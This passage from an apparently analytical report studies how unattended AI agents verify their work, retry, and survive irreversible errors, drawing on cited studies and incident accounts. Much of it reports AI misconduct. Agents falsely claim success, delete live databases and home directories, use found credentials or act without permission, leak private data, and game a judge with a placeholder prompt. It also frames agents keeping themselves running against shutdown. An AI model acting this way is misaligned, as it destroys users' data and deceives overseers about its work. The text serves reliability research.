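Gumaan found that a clean restart, which deletes the failed call before trying again, multiplied exact repeats by 2.6 without changing how many tasks the agent completed. The models always chose their most likely next words, so the same prompt produced the same mistake. If a model chose its words with some randomness, a clean restart would give it another independent attempt.

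Deleting a failed call from an agent's history also loses information. Woo and colleagues inserted errors into the histories of real coding sessions and compared keeping the failed call with removing it. With a recent 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the next action was right 58% of the time when the failed call was kept and 46% when it was removed. With a different Qwen model, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

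A sensible compromise would be to start each new attempt with a short note on what failed and why, leaving out the failed command. OpenClaw's memory files would allow this, though notes don't always help. When Khanal and colleagues gave their agents a notepad, no model scored better on long tasks and some scored worse. Those agents used the notepad within a single run and already had the full history in the prompt, so the notes mostly took up steps. A note may be more useful to an agent starting afresh, which has no other record of the failure.

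## Whether an agent can tell that it has succeeded

An agent working alone has to recognize a correct attempt as well as produce one, because it keeps trying until its verifier accepts something. The verifier may be a test, a second model, or the agent's own reading of the result. The agent stops too early if the verifier accepts a failed attempt, and repeats finished work if the verifier rejects a successful one.

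### The share of accepted attempts that are correct

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts every correct attempt and a fraction f of the incorrect ones (its false acceptance rate). It then accepts an attempt with probability p + (1 − p)f, so the share of accepted attempts that are correct is p/(p + (1 − p)f).

For the household agent, p is 5%. If f is 10%, then 1,000 attempts produce 50 correct results, all accepted, and 950 failures, of which the verifier accepts 95. Only 34% of the accepted attempts are correct, so about two times in three the agent stops on a failure without detecting it. It stops after about seven attempts on average. Allowing more retries doesn't change the 34%, because these odds are the same on every attempt.

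The formula has the same form as p/(p + r), the chance of success before ruin, because a false acceptance also ends the attempts, though it may not end them permanently. An agent that wrongly believes a client has paid will eventually see from its balance that the money never arrived, and it can ask again. But if it wrongly believes that its backups work, it may discover the mistake only after losing the originals.

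Weak agents need much better verifiers than strong agents do. For 95% of accepted attempts to be correct, the verifier can accept about one in 19 failed attempts from an agent that succeeds half the time, but only one in 360 from the household agent.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, October 2026) extends the formula to a limited number of attempts and to verifiers that reject some correct work. If a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of ending up with a correct result within N attempts is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N). For the household agent, this chance is 27% within 10 attempts and 33% within 20, and it levels off at 34%. If the verifier also rejected half of the correct attempts, the limit would fall to 21%. With a perfect verifier, the chance would be 99.4% within 100 attempts.

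Rejecting correct work does the most harm when an agent has few attempts. Iyengar studied a software agent that solved 32.5% of its tasks with one attempt at each. Filtering those attempts through a second model cut the figure to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct solutions and the agent had no further attempts to replace them.

### Picking out the correct attempt

In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that repeated attempts often produced a correct answer that selection methods then failed to pick. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a sample from MATH, a set of difficult math problems. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. They tried three ways of choosing an answer without the answer key: taking the most common one, taking the one that a separate scoring model rated highest, and weighting the vote by those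 scores. All three leveled off at around 100 attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Voting can't identify a rare correct answer. If the right answer turns up in 1% of attempts and some wrong answer in 20%, more attempts only make the wrong answer more certain to win. A better verifier might have identified more of the correct answers. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct answers to an easier set of problems and found valid reasoning behind more than 90% of them, so the model was not just guessing.

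Software tests avoid the need for a vote, but they can accept wrong programs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry short programming tasks until they passed the standard tests, then ran a much more thorough set of tests on the accepted programs. Weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted attempts, the weak model can't match that accuracy by retrying, however much computing it has.

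Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts an agent should allow itself when a false acceptance does harm. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and a false acceptance as a loss of 4. Even if computing were free, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When the loss was large enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

A limit on retries helps because jobs differ in difficulty. In the earlier case, the household agent succeeds half the time on one job in ten and never on the rest. Suppose f is 10% throughout. If the agent makes one attempt at each job, 34% of its accepted attempts are correct. With up to ten attempts per job, the share falls to 13%. With no limit it falls to 9%, because the agent eventually accepts a failed attempt at every impossible job. An agent with an imperfect verifier therefore has another reason to drop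 a job after a few failures and find a different one.

Better models make mistakes that are harder to catch. On the same kind of programming task, Iyengar found that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding about weak models, because GPT-4o wrote far fewer wrong programs. For example, if Vicuna succeeded on 10% of attempts and GPT-4o on 85%, then 88% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 95% of GPT-4o's. But a verifier's error rate may change when an agent switches to a better model.

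### A check after every step

Dividing a long task into parts and checking each one saves a lot of repeated work, but an error that passes one check can spoil all the later parts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out how reliable the checks have to be.

In this model, a task has N steps. At each step, the agent makes up to R attempts and keeps the first one that passes the check. If none passes, the task stops. Let ρ be the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α the highest share of accepted results that are wrong, assuming that everything before that step is correct. The agent gets through one step correctly with probability at least (1 − ρ^R)(1 − α), so it completes all N steps correctly with probability at least [(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N.

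More retries shrink ρ^R, the chance of running out of attempts, but don't change α, the chance that an accepted step is wrong. To guarantee a failure rate of at most δ for a task of N steps, α has to be below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N). For a 95% chance of completing 100 steps, no more than about one accepted step in 1,950 can be wrong. If one in 100 is wrong, the guaranteed chance of completing the task is at most 37%, even with unlimited retries.

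Good checks let an agent succeed with relatively few retries. Liu and colleagues give an example of a 100-step task in which the agent can try each step up to 12 times. The check rejects half of all attempts, and one in every 5,000 results it accepts is wrong. The agent completes the task correctly more than 95% of the time and makes fewer than 200 attempts on average, of the 1,200 allowed.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the agent never repairs a wrong step after accepting it. A real agent might notice the mistake later and go back to fix it. Still, the bound weakens the case for splitting up work. Suppose the agent splits the earlier 80-hour task into eight parts and has a 77% chance of success on each attempt at a part. If the test after each part wrongly accepts 10% of failed attempts, about 3% of accepted parts are wrong, and all eight are right only 79% of the time, although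 the agent would believe it had finished the task every time.

### Why self-checking misses errors

An agent that misreads a client's request will probably check its work against the same misreading, and any test it writes may contain the same mistake. By checking again, it can catch a slip, such as a missing file, but it is much less likely to catch an error caused by something the model doesn't know.

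*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models judge such work. Agents attempted 100 difficult software tasks, then other agents built on the same model reviewed the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct. All three models tested were far too optimistic.

| Model | Reviewer's average estimate | Actual success rate |
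|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviewers' estimates did little to distinguish correct work from failed work. Had they done so, they could have been useful even if they were always too high. Given one success and one failure at random, the reviewer gave the success the higher estimate 51% to 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Agents that saw only the task, before any attempt, did slightly better at 53% to 64%, though the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassured the reviewers. The reviewers could read files but not run tests, so an agent that can run its program should do better.

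Telling reviewers to look for bugs helped somewhat. It cut the share of failed attempts that received an estimate of at least 70% from 72% to 45%. If the household agent accepted attempts with estimates that high, and all of its correct work passed, the instruction would raise the correct share of its accepted attempts from about 7% to about 10%. For the GPT model, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad work equally, so the model was no better at telling them apart.

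Using another company's model to judge the work may not solve the problem. When the three models predicted success or failure in advance, they all agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code more generously than other models' code, but Gemini rated GPT's code higher than its own. Every pairing of judge and coding model showed overconfidence.

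Retrying adds a further difficulty, because the agent must compare attempts at the same task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small Qwen agents on simulated household chores. Early in a run, the agents' confidence separated successes from failures fairly well across different tasks, scoring about 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among attempts at the same task, the scores were only 0.61 and 0.46. Their confidence reflected how hard a chore was more than how well a particular attempt was going.

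#### An agent and a verifier with shared errors

More checks help a great deal if their errors are independent. With f at 10%, two independent checks would together accept only 1% of failures, and the share of the household agent's accepted attempts that were correct would rise from 34% to 84%. A third check would raise it to 98%.

In Iyengar's data, real verifiers' errors are far from independent. Eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to math problems, and a third of the answers fooled at least six of the eight. On average, a judge accepted about 51% of wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, only about 15% of the answers would have fooled six or more. Taking a majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The acceptance rate rose proportionally more for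 wrong answers, so the extra judgments slightly lowered the share of accepted answers that were right.

On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, nine judgments cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised overall success by up to 4.8 percentage points. More checking helps only if most judges recognize that a typical wrong answer is wrong.

Suppose an agent does freelance work and a second model, the verifier, checks each job before delivery. The verifier accepts all good work and catches 90% of failures when its errors are independent of the agent's. If half of the agent's failures are of kinds that neither model can detect, the verifier catches only 45%. The table shows the share of delivered work that is good.

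| Agent's success rate | Independent errors | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.9% | 64.5% |
| 30% | 81.1% | 43.8% |
| 5% | 34.5% | 8.7% |

The agent in the top row could probably stay in business even with shared errors, since nearly two-thirds of its clients would get what they paid for. The household agent could not, because more than nine in ten of its deliveries would be bad. These figures are illustrative, and the proportion of failures that an agent and its verifier share probably varies a lot between kinds of work.

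#### Claiming success after a failure

Agents often report success when the records show that they failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight families of models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

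Other language models were poor at catching these claims. Advani tried five models as judges, with several kinds of instructions, and none scored above 0.65, when guessing would score 0.5. Confident closing messages misled them. A simple program that counted words and phrases did much better. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge. The program would run easily on a household computer. However, half of its flags were false alarms, and it needed 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind to adapt to a new type of work.

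Newer models still have the problem. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's reports on its Claude 5 models now measure false completion claims, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. An agent that delegates its checking could therefore rely on a claim that no one has checked.

Agents may make fewer false claims of success if they have to cite evidence. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) collected 3,600 reports from six models on 100 tasks that had already failed. When the models had to state in a structured report what the evidence supported, they made far fewer of these claims. All the tasks were blocked, so the result doesn't show whether the same rule would make agents doubt work they had done correctly.

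#### Retrying against the verifier

The formula assumes that f is the same on every attempt. But f may rise if the agent uses each rejection to revise its work, because the agent can then learn what satisfies the verifier instead of what the task requires.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an extreme case from a system that repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions for rating software and kept whichever version agreed best with the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The model then produced no ratings, and the system filled in a default of 3 out of 5. The default happened to be closer to the reference scores than the model's earlier ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the useless instructions.

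Wahi's remedy was to base the final decision on fixed, mechanical checks and treat a model's opinion as advice. An unattended agent could apply the same rule, for example by keeping a job open until the payment appears in its account. It also helps if the agent can't edit the check.

### Survival tasks that are easy or hard to check

A mechanical check works only if success produces a definite, observable result. This is true of some, but not all, of the tasks an agent must complete to survive.

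| Task | A possible check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a server running | Load a page from another machine | The server may not restart after a crash |
| Get paid | Read the account balance | The client may reverse the payment later |
| Keep a login | Log in again from a new session | The login may expire |
| Make a working backup | Restore it elsewhere and start the agent | A key or file that exists only on the old machine |
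| Satisfy a client | Wait for a reply | Silence can mean anything |
| Secure a server | Scan for known weaknesses | Weaknesses the scan doesn't cover |
| Find unnoticed mistakes | Review old work | Mistakes the agent doesn't recognize |

For the tasks at the top, one observation that doesn't depend on the model's judgment mostly settles whether the agent succeeded. Their false acceptance rate can be close to zero, so retries remain mostly effective. Security is harder to verify because a server is secure only if every possible attack fails, and the agent can test only the attacks it knows about.

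The agent can therefore check fairly easily whether it has the machine, money and credentials it needs. It can't easily tell whether anybody is about to shut it down, because a hosting company that has noticed the agent may look the same as one that hasn't until it closes the account.

Advani's results fit this pattern. On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, agents claimed success in only 3% of their failures. A separate test used older models and everyday apps. Among failures where the agent made an explicit claim about the outcome, it claimed success in 65.2% on Amazon tasks, which required orders and payments, and 94.5% on Spotify tasks, which mostly involved reading information. The telecom figure comes from a single set of tasks, so something other than the customer's ability to check could explain it.

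The agent also has to run the check. In a typical false claim from the everyday-app test, an agent looked up a lot of information, changed nothing, and reported that it was done.

### Actions that succeed but report failure

A verifier can also make the opposite mistake and count a success as a failure. Suppose an agent pays its server bill, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives and the agent gets an error message. If it assumes the payment failed and tries again, it pays twice.

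If every payment goes through but 20% of confirmations get lost, an agent that retries until it sees a confirmation makes each payment 1.25 times on average. That could bankrupt an agent with a thin profit margin, even without a penalty for sending duplicates.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, August 2026) tested whether checking before a retry prevents duplicates. An agent based on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite was given two simulated office tasks. In one, it had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulator sometimes returned a timeout after carrying out an action, temporarily hid a change, completed only part of an action, or reported a conflict with another change.

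One version of the agent retried immediately after an error. The other first checked whether the action had already taken effect, and retried only if it had not. At the highest fault level, this check reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. It also raised the success rate on the customer task from 64% to 100%. A fifth of those successful runs still contained a duplicate, so the measure of success evidently didn't count every duplicate as a failure.

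A separate comparison on the customer task suggests that the check mattered more than the retry.

| After an uncertain error | Success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry at once | 58% | 42% |
| Check, never retry | 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | 72% | 28% |

These figures show that an agent can lose little by not retrying after an ambiguous error, which counts against the view that more attempts always help. They don't show that never retrying is better, because Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues treat the two versions that checked as comparable.

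An agent that checks too soon may repeat an action that has already worked, because some services take time to show a change. The tested system therefore allowed a third answer, "unknown", after which the agent waited and checked again.

A more dependable protection is an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with each request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service doesn't carry it out again. This works only if the service supports such keys and the agent reuses the original key when it retries. The researchers built their keys partly from the approximate time, so an agent that crashed and created a new key an hour later could still pay twice. To prevent this, the agent would need to save the key to a file before sending the payment.

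The evidence comes from a simulator with two tasks, one model and 25 runs per setting in the main comparison. The researchers wrote the checks, and each check had to cover everything the action was supposed to do. An agent facing an unfamiliar payment page would have to work out for itself where to look. But the principle of checking before retrying doesn't depend on the model, and even the household agent could read its bank balance before paying a bill again.

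## How often agents make errors that cannot be undone

How long an unattended agent can last depends heavily on r, the chance that one attempt ends its run. But r is hard to measure, because an agent may make thousands of attempts before one ends its run, and most tests are far shorter. Much of the evidence comes from accidents that people happened to write about.

### Two deletions and a false alarm

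In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The same request deleted the backups, because Railway kept them with the storage volume that held the data.

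The agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a credential mismatch. According to daily.dev's summary of Railway's account, the agent found an access token on the disk and used it to delete the volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had been trying to fix the mismatch and should have asked first. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) quotes it as calling the deletion of a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one shows that the model could recognize the action as irreversible when asked. That knowledge did not prevent the deletion, which is worrying because an unattended agent has little besides its prior knowledge to protect it from such errors.

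PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, and its customers at first seemed to have lost three months of bookings, but the company had its data back two days later. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway as admitting that deletions requested by a program had taken effect immediately, "with no way to undo it", while customers who deleted something on its website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

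The deletion could be undone only because Railway recovered the data. Earlier the same month, another customer had lost a volume through the same kind of request, and a Railway employee told that customer in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was permanent. A deletion by an unattended agent might well be permanent too.

In the second case, a developer reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to copy the files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The agent completed ten of eleven repair jobs without trouble. The last was to rebuild the test copy.

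Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the existing script couldn't update the test copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, only 7,332 of which were in the old copy.

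The script also destroyed most of the project's local version history. The software that kept the history could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere, and none of the accounts mentions a recovery.

The agent reported the damage itself, but only after the script had finished. The script deleted more than 500 files a second while the model waited for the result, so the model had no chance to stop it partway.

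This case is known only from one developer's account. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the original Reddit post has disappeared, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale. Still, the explanation is specific and technically plausible, so it is probably about right.

A third well-known case probably didn't involve an agent. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, five weeks before its premiere. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown the same day but said it knew nothing about an AI agent (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

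*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the series again for a 2027 premiere. TV4 was investigating its own program, but a named executive's denial is better evidence than an anonymous claim. The original story spread anyway. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation in the summary under the headline, but states in the article itself that an agent deleted the season.

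### When agents damage their own access

The agents in the first two cases kept running after the deletions, and each wrote an explanation of what it had done. The deletions were disasters for the owners, but they counted towards r only if the owners responded by switching the agents off.

An agent comes closer to destroying itself when it deletes a home directory, the folder that holds one user's files and settings. In a Reddit post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a user describes asking Claude's command-line program to clean up an old project. The program ran a command to delete three of the project's folders and `~/`, shorthand for the home directory. When the user asked what had happened, Claude listed the computer's password store and its own credentials among the likely losses.

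A person at the keyboard could restore Claude's access just by logging in again. An unattended agent that kept its only login in that folder would be unable to continue. Nobody has independently confirmed the post, though, and Claude's list shows what the command would have deleted rather than what the user found missing.

Similar accidents have happened with newer models. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes one that occurred during a test of protections against this error. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent was trying to undo an earlier error when it mistook the home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it, which shows that an attempted repair can be more dangerous than the original failure.

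The best-documented case of an agent losing its own access is still the email reset by Ash, an OpenClaw agent, because Shapira and colleagues published the logs from their study. Ash asked for approval twice before the reset, but it asked the researcher who wanted the email deleted, and that researcher had no authority over Ash. Asking for confirmation offers little protection if the agent accepts it from anyone. The secret in the email was a password, so Ash could have suggested changing the password, which would have been much safer.

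Another agent in the study, Flux, lost its access because of a misunderstanding. Flux and Ash were replying to each other at length, and their owner thought they were stuck in an endless loop, panicked, and took Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. Flux took part in later tests, so the shutdown evidently wasn't permanent.

None of these cases is a confirmed example of an unattended agent permanently ending its own run. Ash came closest. It lost its email but could still run.

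### Leaked secrets and wasted money

An agent can also lose control of its accounts by giving information to the wrong person. One researcher told Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned a file with 124 records, mostly unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine messages. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number in its owner's email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it, including the Social Security number and a bank account number.

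Shapira and colleagues invented those details for the test. In real use, a leak like this might do no harm. It might also end the run weeks later, because email accounts often receive the links that reset other passwords. The agents were more careful with requests that looked suspicious, and refused to share their own configuration files.

Agents can waste money through actions that each look harmless. When a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond to each other's messages, they continued for about an hour before stopping by themselves. In another test, when asked to monitor a file, Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition, then announced that the setup was complete. When asked about doing the same for ten files, it correctly warned about wasted resources but left the existing scripts running.

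Simple scripts like those cost almost nothing to run, but a loop that calls a hosted model can be expensive. If two agents together sent a message every ten seconds, at 2 cents a message, they would spend $7.20 an hour, or more than $5,000 a month. An agent that started with $5 would run out of money within the first hour.

Rabanser and colleagues cite two cases of agents acting without permission. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user. An assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it.

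### What controlled tests have measured

Unlike accident reports, tests include the runs that had no accident. Rabanser and colleagues measured safety as well as consistency. In their airline customer-service test, each model did 130 runs, five on each of 26 tasks. A language model then searched the full record of each run for unauthorized changes, wrong charges or refunds, skipped identity checks, and cases where a customer talked the agent into breaking the rules.

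Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, and severe violations were rare. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, which is modest evidence that r falls as models improve.

The safety score can't be used in place of r because it multiplies the chance of a violation by the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs therefore gets the same score as one that commits a severe violation in 1% of runs. If severe violations were fatal and minor ones were not, the first agent would survive and the second would last about 100 runs. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averages hide rare catastrophes.

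The number of runs is also too small to measure a low r. If a model had no severe violations in 130 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. But the 130 runs consist of 26 tasks run five times each, and runs of the same task are not really independent. In the worst case, where all five always end the same way, the test has only 26 independent results and the limit rises to 11%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent runs without a severe violation.

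Other industries require far lower rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours and an industrial safety standard whose strictest level requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000.

Shapira and colleagues studied which failures were possible, not how common they were, but their results allow a very rough estimate of the rate. Six named agents running for two weeks make at most 84 agent-days. If we count only Ash's email reset, there was one serious loss of access in that time. With a single event, the 95% interval runs from about one loss every 15 agent-days to one every nine agent-years. Twenty researchers were also trying to cause failures, which most agents would not face.

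### Why accident reports don't give a rate

Accident reports show that an error is possible and often how it happened. They are little help in estimating how often it happens, because they don't count the attempts that went well. Suppose ten accidental deletions happened in a year and all of them made the news. The rate would be 1 in 100,000 if agents made a million attempts that year, and 1 in 100 million if they made a billion. But if those ten were only one in a thousand of the deletions that happened, a billion attempts would again imply a rate of 1 in 100,000.

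The developer who lost 48,000 files did give a count of ten successful jobs before the eleventh failed. We can't infer a failure rate of 1 in 11 from this, because the developer probably wouldn't have written a post if all eleven had succeeded. Claude was involved in almost all the file deletions above, but we can't conclude that it is unusually destructive, since it may simply be the model that many people use for this kind of work.

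News coverage is also a poor guide to r, because it mostly concerns agents that destroyed something valuable to other people. An agent that deleted its own files on a cheap rented server would stop, and perhaps nobody would notice. Agents could therefore destroy themselves much more often than is reported.

On the other hand, a loss can stay on record as permanent after the data has been recovered. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents. Its summary lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. Some recoveries do become news. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* describes an agent that deleted more than 15,000 family photos while organizing a desktop. The agent used a command that bypassed the trash folder, but Apple's support staff helped the family restore the photos from iCloud.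 Many other people have presumably restored a folder from a backup without reporting it.

All three recoveries depended on human help. Railway restored the database, Apple helped with the photos, and Ash's owner reinstalled its email. Without that help, the same errors would more often be permanent.

It would also be harder to keep an unattended agent away from dangerous commands. Ferreira, writing in Tom's Hardware about a developer whose agent deleted a live database and its snapshots, criticizes the developer for granting it such wide permissions. Limiting permissions is sensible for an assistant, but an agent that has to maintain its own server, pay its own bills and replace its own logins needs wide permissions, because nobody else will do these things.

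### From error rates to expected lifetime

One way to estimate r is to multiply three numbers: the chance that an attempt leads to a hazardous situation, the chance that the agent goes ahead anyway, and the chance that its action destroys something it needs to run. Only the second has been measured even somewhat directly. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's simulated office and server tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to stop in 38% of the hazardous scenarios.

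The other two numbers are guesses, and neither of the following pairs seems absurd. If one attempt in 10 is hazardous and one in 5 of the resulting actions is fatal, r is 0.1 × 0.38 × 0.2, or about 1 in 130. If one attempt in 1,000 is hazardous and one in 100 of the resulting actions is fatal, r is about 1 in 260,000.

If r is the same on every attempt, an agent lasts 1/r attempts on average. The table applies this to the household agent, which succeeds on 5% of attempts, assuming it makes one attempt an hour.

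| Chance of ruin per attempt | Average lifetime | Average successes before ruin | Chance of surviving 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 days | 5 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 weeks | 50 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 months | 500 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 years | 5,000 | 99% |

Most agents would not survive as long as the average, because a few long-lived ones raise it. With r at 1 in 1,000, half would last no more than about four weeks.

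The uncertainty about r matters more here than the household agent's low success rate does. Even if the agent succeeded on nearly every attempt, it would have only about 20 times as many successes before ruin, while the two guesses for r differ by a factor of 2,000.

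## Whether backups and rollback make fatal errors recoverable

An error is fatal only if nothing can restore what it destroyed. If an agent's files are restored each time it deletes them, the deletion is just another failed attempt. People who think retries are enough can therefore answer the ruin argument without claiming that agents are careful.

If recovery works for a share c of the errors that would otherwise end the run, the chance of ruin per attempt falls from r to r(1 − c). The table shows the effect for the household agent, with p at 5% and r at 0.5% before any recovery.

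| Share of ruinous errors recovered (c) | Chance of ruin per attempt | Average needs met before ruin | Chance of meeting fifty needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 10 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 20 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 100 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.005% | 1,000 | 95% |

The agent in the third row is no more capable or careful than the one in the first. But recovering half of its fatal errors isn't nearly enough, so the agent's survival depends heavily on how high c can go.

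### Which actions an agent can undo

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) separate what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. What it knows is the text in its prompt, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point. Its changes to the world are only partly reversible, and the paper sorts actions into four classes by reversibility.

| Class | What undoing it takes | Examples |
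|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing, because the action changed nothing | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | A further action that leaves an acceptable result, at a cost | Sending a correction to an email, canceling a ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

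Zhai and colleagues studied what happens when users change their minds halfway through a task. They prove that once an agent has taken a compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, no planning method can avoid some loss. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and a better planner might have waited before acting. Still, the result suggests that c depends more on the agent's tools than on its model. For example, when Railway put a 48-hour delay on deletions after the PocketOS accident, it made a previously irreversible action reversible for every agent that used the service.

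Compensation is an old idea from database research. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called SagaLLM that prepares a compensating action for each step of a plan and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. Compensating actions can cost more money than an unattended agent has. A $20 cancellation fee is minor for an agent with $200 but could be fatal to one with $5.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare but not negligible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls made through the company's public API and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude judged each call separately, and about half the calls were for software engineering. At that rate, the 12,800-action business plan would include about 100 irreversible actions. Most would be harmless, since Anthropic's example is emailing a customer, which any business has to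 do. If about one in a thousand of the irreversible actions were fatal, the plan would have a 10% chance of ruin.

Irreversible actions look much more common in a count of tools. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 tools that agents can connect to. Of the 203 that change anything, they labeled 115 irreversible. The two figures are compatible if agents spend most of their time reading and editing files. The labels are only drafts, however. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only half the ratings matched the original labels, and most of the others were more pessimistic.

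### Rollback for ordinary assistants

Few agents have had any rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. Several groups have since built rollback mechanisms for ordinary assistants and measured how much they help.

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves the agent's prompt and working folder each time the model makes a decision. An agent that is not making progress can ask for a list of these checkpoints, choose one, and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the prompt and files to that point, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

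They tested it on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 hidden requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed. A run failed when five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
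| Carry on, with a second model blocking unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Return to a chosen checkpoint with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Blocking unsafe actions nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate, while rollback raised it by 25.6 percentage points. Rollback has an advantage over blocking because nobody has to predict which action will do damage. With the smaller model, rollback's advantage over starting again could be due to chance.

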